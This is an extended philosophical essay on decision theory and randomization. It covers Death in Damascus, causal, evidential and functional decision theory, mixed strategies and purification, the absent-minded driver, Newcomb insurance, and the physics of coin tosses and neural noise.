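Suppose Death predicts the agent by running a copy, or a near copy, of her decision procedure. If her procedure outputs "stay", so does his copy, and he waits in Damascus. If it outputs "go to Aleppo", he waits there instead, so each city is worth 0. If her procedure outputs "buy the coin", his copy does too, but that doesn't tell him which city the coin will send her to. Buying the coin is worth 500 − 1 = 499, so she should buy it.

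These are the EDT values, but Soares and Levinstein use a blackmail case to argue against settling for EDT. An honest predictor knows whether the agent's house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of two things is true: the house is sound and she will pay, or it is infested and she won't. She gets the letter. Under EDT she should pay, because paying is evidence that the house is sound, even though it doesn't remove termites. Under FDT she should refuse, because the output of her algorithm affects whether she gets a letter but not whether she has termites. In the Death case, her algorithm does affect where Death is.

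FDT therefore gives the agent a reason to buy the coin that doesn't commit her to paying blackmailers. But FDT is incomplete, as Soares and Levinstein admit, because nobody has a full theory of what would be true if a fixed algorithm had a different output, or of how similar two algorithms must be for one to vary with the other. Randomness makes this harder. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, nondeterminism weakens the link between an agent and a predictor's model of her but doesn't remove it. In Ahmed's story, the link holds for the agent's decision to buy the coin but not for the city where she ends up.

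Soares and Levinstein give the CDT agent a "mental coin" that seems patternless to her but that Death can foresee. Their argument works only if Death's copy of her reproduces whatever produces the mental toss. If the copy followed her reasoning but made its own fresh draw, Death would be a sampling predictor, and she could get a 50 per cent chance of survival without paying the dollar.

### Deliberating until the options tie

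The replies to Ahmed depend on how a follower of CDT revises her opinion until the two cities tie. The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled this kind of deliberation, and *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) gives the rule as a formula, in which the probability of an act changes at a rate proportional to the act's advantage over its rival.

Leave the merchant out for a moment, and let *p* be her probability of going to Aleppo, and so also her credence that Death is there. The advantage of Aleppo is

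(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

This is positive when *p* is below one half and negative when it is above, so *p* moves towards one half from either side and stops there, at the equilibrium of the deliberation. Armendt notes that if the agent revises her opinion in separate steps, she may overshoot and swing back and forth, but she will still settle if the swings shrink.

Suppose the merchant gives 50 per cent to tossing the coin, 30 per cent to staying in Damascus and 20 per cent to going to Aleppo. If Death picks a city at random when he expects a toss, he is in Damascus with probability 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55. Aleppo is then worth 0.55, Damascus 0.45, and the coin 0.5 minus the fee. She leans towards Aleppo, which makes Damascus look better, and so on. Lu shows that she can settle only where she is evenly split between the cities and certain that she won't toss, because every option she might still take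 must then be equally good, and the coin can never be as good as both cities.

Philosophers who accept this picture disagree about whether she has to reach the equilibrium. As Armendt describes the debate, Frank Arntzenius holds that an ideally rational person is always at the equilibrium, and that the story of how she gets there only helps us understand it. James Joyce holds that she must use all the free information she can get before she decides, and that her own changing evaluations are free information until she reaches equilibrium. Armendt requires neither. On his account, CDT endorses whatever looks best on her current beliefs at every stage, so if something interrupts her when she is 80 per cent sure of staying, she should go to Aleppo. He adds that thinking takes time, so it can be rational to stop early, and he advises anyone who sees how the deliberation will end to "just pick".

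None of these refinements makes the coin worth buying, because the calculation that ruled it out holds for every value of *c*.

### Is settling at one half a way of randomizing?

At the end of this process, the agent is as uncertain about her own act as if a fair coin would decide it. William Harper took the comparison literally. Lu reports that he thought only the even mixture was permissible and that the agent would have "reasoned himself into becoming a chance device". Arntzenius makes the two equivalent by definition, so that acting while your credence in going to Aleppo is one half is performing the fifty-fifty mixed act. Joyce lets the agent pick either city for no reason. Khan explains that on Joyce's view she can also choose a mixed act if she has a chance device, but that Skyrms's agent can choose only definite acts, so she is simply undecided.

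One might prefer that the agent have a randomizing device, such as a coin, because a credence of one half doesn't favor either option. Something else has to settle her choice, and the credence doesn't specify what.

Soares and Levinstein give an argument for treating her as a coin anyway. If she often faces situations like this one and always ends up with a credence of one half, then she should go each way about half the time, or her credences would be badly calibrated. That seems right, but it only concerns how often she goes each way. Her choices could follow an order that Death has noticed and she never has, in which case he would be waiting for her every time even though her credences were perfectly calibrated.

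Settling at one half is randomizing in the sense that she can't foresee her act, which is what Zollman's definition of a mixed strategy requires. Death may still be able to foresee it, depending on what he knows about whatever tips her decision. Harper saw that he needed an assumption here, and in a passage that Lu quotes, he assumes that Death can't foresee the result of a chance device, "internal or external". Ahmed makes that assumption only about the merchant's coin.

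### Four versions of the story

Schwarz's blog post *Dicing with death*, which shares its title with Ahmed's paper, works through all the combinations. Here are the average payoffs it gives, with survival scaled to 1:

| Does Death foresee the coin? | Does he foresee how indecision ends? | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | ½ | ½ − f |
| Yes | No | ½ | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 | ½ − f |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |

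The third row is Ahmed's story, the only one in which the CDT agent does worse. The second row reverses the setup, with Death foreseeing the coin but not the mind, so Ben survives half the time and Anna never does. Schwarz counts the top two rows as counterexamples to EDT.

Someone on Ahmed's side would naturally object that this count is unfair, and the objection has some merit. In the top two rows, the CDT agent benefits from indecision because her deliberation leaves her undecided, while the EDT agent doesn't because indecision isn't among her options. If she can choose to leave things open until the last moment, as Ben does, then EDT values that choice at one half in both rows, and she does as well as the CDT agent. The table still shows that the case against CDT needs a Death who can foresee how a mind breaks ties but can't foresee a coin toss, which is the difference between Ben and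 Anna that needs a justification.

Schwarz also denies that CDT really recommends indecision in the third row. In Skyrms's models, the agent compares each option with the value of staying in her present state of mind. The value of being undecided is normally the average of the options' values, but it needn't be. If Death foresees how her indecision will end, an undecided agent can be certain of dying, so indecision is worth 0. From that same state of mind, each city looks to be worth one half and the coin one half minus the fee. Every option looks better than staying undecided, so indecision is unstable. Deciding on a city is also unstable, and so is deciding on the coin, since once she is sure of tossing it she would do better to save the fee and go straight to a city.

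This correction is right, because the usual derivation of the fifty-fifty equilibrium values indecision as if Death couldn't see how it would end, and in this story he can. But it doesn't save CDT from Ahmed's argument, which needs only the premise that CDT fails to recommend the coin. If the agent has no stable option, CDT still gives the agent no reason to buy the coin.

Schwarz considers either saying that decision theory gives no answer in such cases or adding a rule for choosing among unstable states. By the measure the post proposes, the best of these states is being set on the coin, which is worth ½ − f, while being set on a city or being undecided is worth 0. EDT gives the same values. The rule wouldn't make CDT agree with EDT everywhere, because in Newcomb's problem taking both boxes is stable, so the rule doesn't apply.

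The new rule would have a drawback, however, as another case from Soares and Levinstein shows. In Death on Olympus, travel between the cities is free, and the agent can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If Death isn't there, she survives and is $1 down. If he is, she dies, but first has a conversation with the gods that leaves her 500 better off overall. If her choice had no bearing on Death's, she would do better in either city than on the mountain, wherever he was. Yet being set on a city is worth 0 and being set on Olympus is worth 500. If Death also foresees how any indecision would end, no state is stable, and the new rule selects Olympus. A defender of CDT who takes both boxes because they pay more in every state could hardly accept that choice.

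Schwarz has one more argument, about the fee. Suppose the merchant wants the agent's arms. Under EDT she should still agree if she would give up her arms for a 50 per cent chance of living. But once she is confident that she will toss the coin, she can reason that Death has had to guess, so walking straight to Aleppo would give her the same chance and let her keep her arms. This makes tossing look less obviously rational, but it won't persuade anyone who already doubts CDT. Death foresees what happens when people plan to toss but walk straight to Aleppo instead, so none of them survive.

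### How could Death foresee the mind and not the coin?

Lu accepts Ahmed's calculation but challenges the story. Lu asks how Death can know which city an agent will end up in if she can have no reason for ending up there and can't know it beforehand. Lu argues that the agent faces a proper decision problem only if she has an explanation of Death's knowledge that she can believe, and considers two such explanations.

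Death might predict her from statistics about her past behaviour. Lu replies that a meeting with Death is a unique event, so no record could show what she does at one. But this overlooks the many ties she must have broken before, such as between two identical tins on a shelf or two empty seats. Any habit in those choices might also affect her choice when she meets Death.

Or Death might simulate her thinking. Lu answers that the simulation could follow her only as far as the tie, because from there on her act "will seem stochastic from your epistemic perspective". But Death isn't confined to her perspective. The participant who lets the digits of her phone number decide doesn't know what she will do either, yet anyone who knows the rule and the number can work it out. A simulation of her reasons alone must stop at the tie, but it may get further if it also covers whatever tips her.

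Lu is right, then, that Ahmed's story needs an explanation. Lu grants that there may be other explanations besides these two, but takes their failure as strong reason to suspect that the story isn't a genuine decision problem. However, another explanation is easy to supply. We can stipulate that when Death writes in his book, whatever tips her decision is already fixed and accessible to him, while nothing yet fixes how the coin will land. This explanation depends on what is fixed and what Death knows. It would work just as well if the device in her pocket were deterministic and an event in her brain were truly chancy, in which case she should rely on her brain instead.

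Lu also asks why anyone should pay the merchant when she could randomize for free, either in her head or by flipping the penny she would have paid him. If Death can't foresee these either, she should save her money, but then she is in the case in the top row of Schwarz's table, not Ahmed's case. Armendt's warning against "solving" a decision problem by adding options to it applies here.

In the last part of the reply, Lu accepts the story as told and uses two penalty kicks to try to explain away the coin's appeal. In the first, the goalkeeper has saved 99 per cent of the penalties he has faced by reading the kicker's face and muscles. The kicker has a gadget that gives her an electric shock and makes her brain choose a side at random, but leaves a small scar. She should obviously press the button as she kicks, and CDT gives the same verdict, because the keeper hasn't yet made his prediction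 and the shock leaves him nothing useful to read. In the second, the keeper has the same record, but he predicts her choice as she steps onto the pitch and then shuts his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget would now give her only a scar, that Death is like this second keeper, and that people want the coin because they imagine the first.

Lu is right that Death has already made his prediction and that nothing the player does now can affect it. But if the blind keeper's 99 per cent record holds for everyone who picks her own side, those players score once in a hundred kicks, while players with the gadget score fifty times. Anyone who accepts those figures has the same reason to press the button as before, and those who find pressing it pointless probably doubt that a keeper with his eyes shut could have such a record. Lu anticipates this doubt and insists that Death is no less strange, which is true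 but doesn't settle the disagreement. Lu concedes that followers of CDT would fare badly in Ahmed's story, and blames their situation.

### Random, or just unreadable?

Zollman thinks that people who recommend the coin confuse two of its effects. It makes the agent uncertain about what she will do, and it makes Death uncertain about it too. Only Death's uncertainty helps her. If she could firmly decide on Aleppo in a way Death couldn't foresee, she would be just as well off, and she would know where she was going. She accepts her own uncertainty because the story gives her no other way to make Death uncertain.

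In poker, a player can be unpredictable to her opponent without randomizing. Zollman describes a simplified version of a game that Richard Bellman and David Blackwell analysed in 1949. Each of two players puts in $1 and gets a card with a number between 0 and 1. One player's card is face up. The other player, who alone has seen her own card, may bet $2. Suppose the open card is 0.6. The bettor should bet with every higher card and bluff with a third of her losing cards. She could use dice to decide when to bluff, but bluffing whenever her card is below 0.2 works equally well. Under this rule she always knows what she will do. Her opponent can't see her card, and a third of her bets are bluffs, so calling and folding are equally good for him.

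This rule would be useless against Death if he could foresee her card or read her mind after she had looked at it. How to keep an act unpredictable depends on who is predicting it. Zollman makes the same point about a player's "tells", the mannerisms that give a bluff away. Choosing at random helps her against an opponent who can only follow her reasoning, but not against one who can read her tells, because her face will reveal the result.

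Ahmed's story leaves open whether Death can still read the agent's mind after she has looked at the coin, learned that she is to go to Aleppo, and set off. If he can, and can still act on what he reads, Zollman says that she will be unhappy with her choice as soon as she learns the result and will want to toss another coin. If Death could read her mind only before the toss, she has no such regret.

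In the story, Death can't change his appointment, so what matters is what he foresaw yesterday, not what he can read in her mind today. If he could foresee every thought she would ever have, he would have foreseen her thinking "it's heads" and so known how the coin would land, even if he knew nothing about coins. He can therefore be ignorant of the toss only if his foresight of her mind stops before she sees the result, or if she never learns it. For example, she could have the merchant toss the coin out of her sight and drive her to the city it selects in a closed carriage.

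## Can a mind randomize without a device?

Most people who need to be unpredictable have no randomizing device and must rely on their own minds. Game theorists have had to explain how a mixed strategy could describe such people, because players in most of the games they study don't toss a coin or use anything like it.

Zollman uses the game of matching pennies. When Anna and Ben play, each chooses which side of a coin to place face up on the table, and then they look at both coins. Anna wins a dollar from Ben if the sides match and loses a dollar to him if they differ.

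No pair of definite choices is stable, because whoever has just lost would have done better with the other side. Let *q* be the probability that Ben shows heads. Anna's average winnings, in dollars, are:

Heads: q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

Tails: (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

These are equal only when q = ½, and the same holds for Ben. So in the game's only Nash equilibrium, where each player does as well as possible against the other's strategy, both show heads half the time.

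But if Ben shows heads with probability one half, every strategy gives Anna an expected payoff of 0, so she has no reason to play fifty-fifty instead of always showing heads. Why would she randomize, then, and what do the probabilities describe?

On the most literal reading, Anna tosses her coin to decide which side to show. The argument for tossing is that it is safe, because she averages 0 even if Ben knows she is doing it. If she showed heads three-quarters of the time and Ben, as a distribution predictor, knew this, he would always show tails, and she would lose an average of 50 cents a round. Zollman gives the example of the poker player Annie Duke, whose opponent Erik Seidel knew her game well and adapted faster than she could. She beat him after switching to a strategy that limited her worst losses. Classical decision theory gives safety no special standing, however, so if Anna thinks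 Ben is even slightly more likely to show heads, she should show heads every time.

### Harsanyi's private tastes

Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, found a way to do without a coin toss. Suppose Anna slightly likes or dislikes showing heads, so that it is worth an extra *a* cents to her, where *a* is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. Ben has his own taste, *b*, with the same range. Each knows their own taste but only the range of the other's.

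Let *p* be the probability that Anna shows heads. In cents, heads is now worth 100(2q − 1) + a to her and tails is worth 100(1 − 2q), so she should show heads when

a > 200(1 − 2q)

and by the same reasoning Ben should show heads when

b > 200(2p − 1)

If each expects the other to choose heads with probability one half, both thresholds are 0, and each should follow their own taste. Half of all tastes favor heads, so both expectations are correct. No other odds would work. If Ben leaned towards heads, Anna would lean towards heads to match him, but then he would do better to lean towards tails.

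Anna now has a reason for what she does, if only a fraction of a cent, and she knows what she will do. Game theorists call this result purification, because it replaces a mixed strategy with pure ones. It doesn't require balanced tastes. In Zollman's example, tastes run from −1 to 2, so two-thirds of players like heads. If those are cents, Anna should show heads only when she likes it by more than about half a cent. She then shows heads 50.1 per cent of the time and Ben 49.9 per cent, and both figures approach one half as the tastes shrink. (The formula Zollman prints counts the tastes below the threshold instead of those above it, but its limit of one half is right.)

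Suppose Ben buys a scanner that reads Anna's taste before each round. He can now predict her every move, so she loses a dollar each round instead of breaking even on average. If she tosses a coin after the scan instead of following her taste, her average goes back to 0. Her mind is therefore as good as a coin only when her opponent can't read it. Weaker tastes would make the scanner harder to build, but a reading would still be worth a dollar a round to Ben, even if the taste itself were worth a thousandth of a cent to Anna.

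A poker player can use a rougher version of the same method by letting her bets depend on how much money her opponent has or how long she has been at the table. An opponent who doesn't know which facts she uses will struggle to find the pattern, even though the player could explain every bet.

### Whose uncertainty is it?

In a 1995 paper on Nash equilibrium, which Zollman quotes, Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger describe a view on which "players do not randomize; each player chooses some definite action". On this view, the probabilities describe what the other players believe. If Anna's strategy is fifty-fifty, that only means Ben can't tell which side of her coin she will show. Her choice could come from a private taste or from anything else he doesn't know about.

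Zollman says that game theorists who study players' beliefs have reached something like a consensus on this view. He adds that accepting it means abandoning his original question of why anyone would choose to be uncertain about her own act.

On this reading, whether Anna's strategy is mixed depends on who is predicting her. For Ben, it is pure if he has his scanner and mixed if he doesn't. This is a problem for the distribution predictor, who is supposed to find out a person's odds by examining her. If she is going to toss a fair coin, he can find out about the coin. But if a private taste will settle her choice, a thorough examination would give him certainty, so the fifty-fifty he reports only reflects how much he examined. Similarly, when Ben faces the two boxes, his friend's estimate of fifty-fifty reflects how much the friend knew about Ben and may have nothing to do with chance.

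### Does wavering count as a mixed strategy?

Zollman's definition requires that the agent herself be uncertain, and that she chose this uncertainty when she could have been more certain. A brain could supply the uncertainty as well as a coin could.

Whether Ben's wavering meets this test depends on why he wavers. If he could have settled the matter an hour ago but decided to leave it open so that nobody, himself included, could know what he would do, he has adopted a mixed strategy. He hasn't adopted one if he was trying to make up his mind and ran out of time. In both cases he could be equally torn, with the same odds of choosing each option, and equally hard to predict.

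Arbitrary picking doesn't usually meet the test either. A shopper who takes one of two identical tins has no reason for taking that one, and perhaps couldn't have said beforehand which it would be. But she never preferred not to know, so her choice is a pure strategy adopted for no reason.

A coin can't replace this kind of picking. Following the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, Zollman points out that someone who is indifferent between two options is also indifferent between all the coins she might toss to choose one, so she has even more options to pick from. Even after Anna has settled on a fair coin, she has to pick which side will stand for which option. She therefore makes an arbitrary choice in her head before she tosses, but it does no harm because a fair coin gives each option the same odds either way.

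Devices do have one practical advantage, which is that their results are easier to hide from the person randomizing. Someone who strictly prefers a mixture to either act may want to randomize again once she learns the result. With a coin, she can avoid this by having a friend toss it and act on the result for her, as a traveler does in one of Zollman's examples. Hiding the result is harder with an internal randomizer, because she normally learns it by finding herself about to act on it, while she can still change her mind. But the friend could also choose at random in his own head, so hiding the result from her doesn't require a coin.

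### When noise helps a limited mind

In every case so far, someone has been trying to predict the agent. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, asks whether randomizing can help when nobody is doing so, or at least when her choice doesn't affect the state of the world. He gives the agent free access to coins of any bias. The classical argument about averages implies that she will never strictly benefit from them, but he finds two ways to avoid this conclusion.

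One reason to randomize is a lack of time. A soccer player taking a penalty might fool the goalkeeper more than half the time if she could study him at length. She can't, but kicking to a random side guarantees her an even chance of sending the ball where he doesn't dive. Icard's principle is that when she can't think any further, she should take the option that looks best, even if it involves randomizing. He admits that this isn't deep. The example is consistent with the physicist E. T. Jaynes's view that a non-random method always does better if you are willing to think harder.

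The other is limited memory, and more thinking doesn't remove it. Suppose an observer watches a biased coin that lands heads either 99 per cent or 90 per cent of the time, and she considers the two equally likely. She can remember only her current guess. Without randomizing, her best method is to guess 99 until the first tail and then guess 90 forever. After 100 tosses she will be right about 68 per cent of the time. After 500 she is hardly better than chance, because even the 99 per cent coin has almost certainly produced a tail and she can't switch back.

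Suppose she now returns to guessing 99 with a probability of about 3 per cent each time she sees a head. She will be right about 77 per cent of the time, however long she watches. Randomizing lets her abandon a mistaken guess without counting anything. Icard takes this from work by Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover, who proved that randomizing helps in problems of this kind.

Icard has a more everyday example. A driver will meet 35 stop signs on empty roads. At each one there is a 10 per cent chance that a police officer is watching, and a ticket would cost her 20. Each stop wears out the car more than the last, so stopping *K* times costs 1.1 to the power *K*. With a good memory, she should stop at 32 signs and skip 3, for an expected cost of 27.1. If she can't remember what she did at earlier signs, always stopping costs 28.1 and always skipping costs 71 on average. Skipping each sign with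 probability one tenth has an expected cost of 27.4. Compared with always stopping, randomizing saves her about 70 per cent as much as a good memory would.

### The absent-minded driver

The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein made a smaller problem of this kind famous in 1997. In Zollman's version, a philosophy professor drives home past two identical barns, and her turn is just after the second. Getting home is worth 3. If she turns after the first barn, she gets hopelessly lost, which is worth 0. If she misses both turns, she loses some time, which is worth 1. When she sees a barn, she can't remember whether she has already passed one.

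If her policy is to turn at a barn, she turns at the first and gets 0. If her policy is to drive on, she gets 1. Suppose instead that she turns with probability *p* each time. She gets home if she drives past the first turning and takes the second, which has probability p(1 − p), and she misses both with probability (1 − p)². Her expected payoff is

3p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + p − 2p²

The expected payoff is highest at p = ¼, where it is 9/8. She could get this probability by tossing two fair coins and turning only if both land heads. One fair coin wouldn't help, because at p = ½ the expected payoff is 1.

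She needs a fresh result at each barn. If she tosses the coins once in her office and follows that result at both barns, she either turns at the first or drives past both, so she never gets home and her expectation is only 1 − p. Likewise, if her brain responds identically at both barns, she can't get more than 1. Noise in her neurons would serve her well if it differed from one barn to the next.

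She doesn't need to be unpredictable, though, because nobody is trying to outguess her. Her payoff would be the same even if someone could foresee every toss. She could even do better with a completely regular device. Suppose she has a switch that alternates between "turn" and "drive on" each time she presses it, and she doesn't know which comes first. Half the time it sends her home and half the time it gets her lost, for an average of 1.5. The switch does better than the coins because it stores one piece of information between the barns, which she can't do herself.

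Zollman raises a difficulty about whether she will keep to her plan. In every four trips at p = ¼, she sees the first barn four times and the second three times on average, so when she sees a barn she thinks it is the second with probability 3/7. Turning for certain is then worth 3 × 3/7 = 9/7, which Zollman says is more than keeping to her plan. But 9/8 was the plan's value when she left the office. From a barn, it is worth

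4/7 × 9/8 + 3/7 × 3/2 = 9/7

so she has no reason to abandon it. A conflict appears only if she thinks of herself as resetting the odds for both barns at once while keeping the 3/7. She would then want to turn with probability 5/8, which gives a calculated payoff of about 1.45. Whether she should think of her choice in that way is a matter of dispute, and it doesn't depend on where her randomness comes from.

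### Surprising yourself with a rule

The phone-number rule from Neal's paper would not help the professor. The sum of the digits is the same at both barns, so the rule gives her only one unpredictable result.

The rule also gives little protection against a predictor. If he knows that she will use it, he can predict her choice with a phone book, without simulating her brain. He would need to simulate her thoughts only to learn that she would think of that rule.

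Computer programs often randomize in a similar way, using a procedure that calculates random-looking numbers from a stored value. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) points out that to predict such a program, an adversary would need its source code, the exact state of the machine, and the content of any random input, such as a video stream or the output of a hardware randomizer. The paper concludes that programs can arguably almost always randomize independently in practice, but allows that some agents may be unable to.

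Anna's rule corresponds to the source code and her phone number to the stored value. The number is too easy to find. She could use something more private, but a good enough mind reader could find anything stored in her memory. He couldn't find a result that nothing has yet determined, whether it will come from a device in her pocket or from her brain.

She might also wait until the last moment and choose haphazardly from a hundred such rules. Icard quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's joke that "random numbers should not be generated with a method chosen at random". Knuth's advice is sound for producing good random numbers, but for Anna the haphazard choice is the only part of the procedure that the predictor can't look up. However, in making that choice she is just wavering again, between rules instead of boxes.

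Arntzenius didn't think people have a chance device in their heads. Icard replies that the firing of neurons may provide something like one, but he grants that nobody knows whether a person can use it on purpose.

### Newcomb insurance

Neal thinks that some people will randomize in their heads without ever deciding to. His example is a two-stage problem of Ahmed's called Newcomb insurance. The first stage is like Newcomb's problem, except that the opaque box contains either $100 or nothing and the transparent box is empty. Before anyone opens the opaque box, the participant must also bet on whether the prediction was right. If she bets that it was right, she wins $25 or loses $75. If she bets that it was wrong, she wins $75 or loses $25. Her total winnings are:

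| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Take both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Take both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

Suppose the predictor is right 80 per cent of the time. Whatever he predicted, taking both boxes and betting "wrong" pays $50 more than taking one and betting "right", and taking one and betting "wrong" pays $50 more than taking both and betting "right". A follower of CDT who plans both stages together should therefore bet "wrong". But once she has taken her boxes, betting "right" is worth 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 75 = $5 on average, so under CDT she should now bet "right", even though one of the plans that bet "wrong" would have paid her $50 more whichever boxes she took. Critics of EDT complain that a one-boxer could have done better, and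 Ahmed's main aim was to show that the same complaint applies to followers of CDT.

Neal is more interested in how she would choose between the two plans that bet "wrong". Let *p* be her probability that the predictor expected one-boxing. Taking one box is worth $75 and taking both is worth 175p − 25(1 − p) = 200p − 25. These are equal when p = ½. As in Death in Damascus, leaning towards either option makes the other look better, so her deliberation settles at one half.

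To show how that could turn into an act, Neal describes a screen that displays "1" or "2" and a button that switches between them. A bell rings when ten minutes are left. At some moment near the end, which she can't judge to within a few seconds, a hidden timer makes the displayed number her final choice. Let *q* be her probability of ending up with one box. Then

p = 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

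If *q* is below one half, so is *p*, and one box looks better. She puts the screen on "1" or leaves it there, which raises *q*. Once *q* passes one half, she switches to "2". She keeps switching back and forth until the timer stops her, and the screen shows each number about half the time. The odds needn't be even; if the transparent box held $20, she would balance at q = ⅓.

Neal concludes that the agent's reasoning has become a form of mental randomization, even though she was only trying to follow causal decision theory (CDT). He thinks a rule against randomizing would in this case also forbid using CDT, and the problem would no longer test anything of interest.

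He also argues that her behavior makes the problem impossible by ordinary means. If the predictor can't foresee where the screen will stop, he is right about her half the time at q = ½, whatever he predicts. But Newcomb insurance requires the predictor to be right more than three-quarters of the time, since otherwise betting on "right" would never be attractive. He would have to foresee exactly when she presses the button, which could depend on an uncomfortable chair or a passing thought about dinner. Statistics about people like her wouldn't give him even 80 per cent accuracy.

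That part of the argument is persuasive, but the example isn't a clean case of a mind randomizing by itself, because the result also depends on a hidden timer outside her head. A predictor who could foresee every press of the button would still need to know when the timer would stop. Neal's first version of the story comes closer to an internal randomizer, because the countdown is visible and so the result depends on the exact timing of her last few presses. She also might not keep switching. On Armendt's account of CDT, she could notice where her deliberation was going and just pick, as the shopper does with the tins.

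She has not adopted a mixed strategy by Zollman's definition either, because she never prefers to be uncertain. At every moment she is trying to choose the better number, and she is uncertain because she knows she will soon change her mind.

Neal considers whether the predictor might succeed by simulating her thoughts in detail. She would then have to allow that she might be the simulation. In that case, he finds that taking one box and betting "right" is a stable choice under CDT, worth close to $125, so she wouldn't need to randomize. But he doubts that anyone could simulate her accurately enough, because when she is so evenly balanced between the two numbers, even a tiny error in the simulation could grow until it changed her choice.

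## Are coins harder to predict than brains?

A tossed coin, like Neal's finely balanced chooser, is hard to predict because tiny errors can grow. In the stories so far, writers stipulate what Death or the predictor can foresee. For real observers this is a factual question, and the evidence includes 350,757 coin tosses, most of them on video.

### Why a toss is hard to call

*Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard model of coin tossing. In this model, a toss is deterministic but looks random because very small differences in the launch lead to different results.

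Take the simplest case. Anna's coin leaves her thumb heads up, spins end over end without wobbling, and lands in her hand at the height where it started. If it leaves at *u* metres per second and makes *N* turns per second, it is in the air for 2u/g seconds, where *g* is 9.8, the acceleration due to gravity. The number of turns it makes is

n = 2uN/g

The coin lands heads up if *n*, the number of turns it makes, is within a quarter of a whole number, and tails up otherwise. At 2.45 metres per second and 40 turns per second, it spends half a second in the air and makes exactly 20 turns, so it lands heads. If Anna launches it 1.25 per cent faster, it makes an extra quarter-turn, which takes it to the boundary between heads and tails. If her launch speed varies by 5 per cent either way, *n* can be anything from 19 to 21, and exactly half of that range gives heads.

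The mathematician Joseph Keller showed that at high launch speeds, half of this ideal coin's starting conditions lead to heads and half to tails (Math Tourist, *Coin Toss Randomness*, 2021). The coin is exactly fair only in the limit of infinite speed and spin, according to Physics Today (2011).

A steady enough launch removes the randomness from a coin toss. The statistician Persi Diaconis had engineers at Harvard build a mechanical coin flipper, and found that a coin launched in exactly the same way landed the same way. Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004) attributes the usual randomness to "sloppy humans", whose tosses differ in height, speed and the angle of the catch.

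So Anna's external randomizer gets much of its randomness from her own body. Her hand never moves in quite the same way twice, and the spinning coin magnifies the difference. *Are coin flips quantum random to my conscious brain-parts?*, a forum question, asks for an estimate to support a claim its poster had often heard, that the thumb's movement nearly determines the result. To be certain of nine tosses out of ten with the ideal coin, an observer would have to measure the launch precisely enough to know the number of turns to within a fortieth of a turn, or about one part in 800. A good camera might measure the launch that precisely, but only after the coin had left Anna's thumb, half a second before it landed.

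### The side it started on

Real coins wobble, which gives a predictor a little information before the toss. Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery worked out how much. Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026) explains their model with an imaginary arrow that sticks straight out of one face of the coin.

Suppose the arrow points straight up at the start. If the coin doesn't wobble, the arrow swings over and back, and it spends half its time above the horizontal. If the coin wobbles, the arrow circles around a tilted axis, and more of its circle is above the horizontal than below. The axis keeps its direction throughout the flight because angular momentum is conserved. If ψ is the angle between the arrow and the axis, and θ is how far the arrow has travelled around its circle, the height of its tip is

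cos²ψ + sin²ψ cos θ

The starting side faces up whenever this is positive. For angles between 45 and 90 degrees, the share of the time that it does so is

½ + (1/π) arcsin(cot²ψ)

At 90 degrees there is no wobble and the share is one half. At 80 degrees it is 51 per cent. At 45 degrees or less the height is never negative, so the coin never turns over, even if it seems to spin.

Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery used ribbons attached to coins and high-speed video to measure the wobble in ordinary tosses, and predicted that a coin would land on its starting side about 51 per cent of the time. Su estimates in *Are Coins Fair?* that it would take about 250,000 tosses to tell 51 per cent from 50 with any confidence. That is a strict standard, since the standard error is already down to half a percentage point after 10,000 tosses. But an earlier attempt with 40,000 tosses was inconclusive. The coin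 landed on its starting side 51.2 per cent of the time for one tosser, who always started with heads up, and 50.1 per cent of the time for the other, who always started with tails up.

Bartoš and colleagues recruited 48 people to toss 44 kinds of coins. Five students contributed about 75,000 tosses for their bachelor's theses, 35 people contributed 203,000 at "coin flipping marathons" of up to 12 hours, and the rest came from volunteers who answered a call on Twitter. They tossed in sequences of about 100, choosing the starting side for the first toss at random and starting each later toss with the side that had just landed up.

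The coins landed on their starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 50.6 to 50.9. They landed heads 50.0 per cent of the time, so the bias was towards the starting side and not towards either face. The bias varied between people: ten of the 48 got the same side less than half the time, while one got it 60.1 per cent of the time in 2,800 tosses. In the model, a bias that large would require an axis tilted about 29 degrees from a clean spin. The bias shrank as people practised, perhaps because they learned to toss with less wobble.

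A predictor who knows which side will face up before Anna's toss can therefore be right about 50.8 per cent of the time. This doesn't change her average payoff in Newcomb's problem, but in Death in Damascus it lowers her chance of survival from 50 per cent to 49.2 per cent. She can restore the 50 per cent chance by making sure nobody can know the starting side beforehand.

### Generators and quantum devices

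Anyone who has the code and stored value of a pseudorandom generator, the kind of program described earlier, can predict its output as far ahead as they like. Unlike predicting a coin toss, this requires no delicate measurement. Without the stored value, nobody is known to predict a well-designed generator's output appreciably better than chance.

On the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics, an observer with complete access to a quantum device could still only guess its result. On some others, hidden facts determine the result, but no observer could learn enough about them to predict it.

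### Noise in the brain

Brains have physical sources of noise too. The channels that let charge in and out of a nerve cell open and close partly at random, because heat jostles their molecules. A signal that reaches a synapse, the junction between two cells, often fails to release the chemical that would pass it on. Much of this noise averages out over many cells, but when somebody is as evenly balanced between options as Ben, a small fluctuation might determine his choice. Whether such noise involves objective chance or just very complicated mechanics is as unsettled as it is for a coin.

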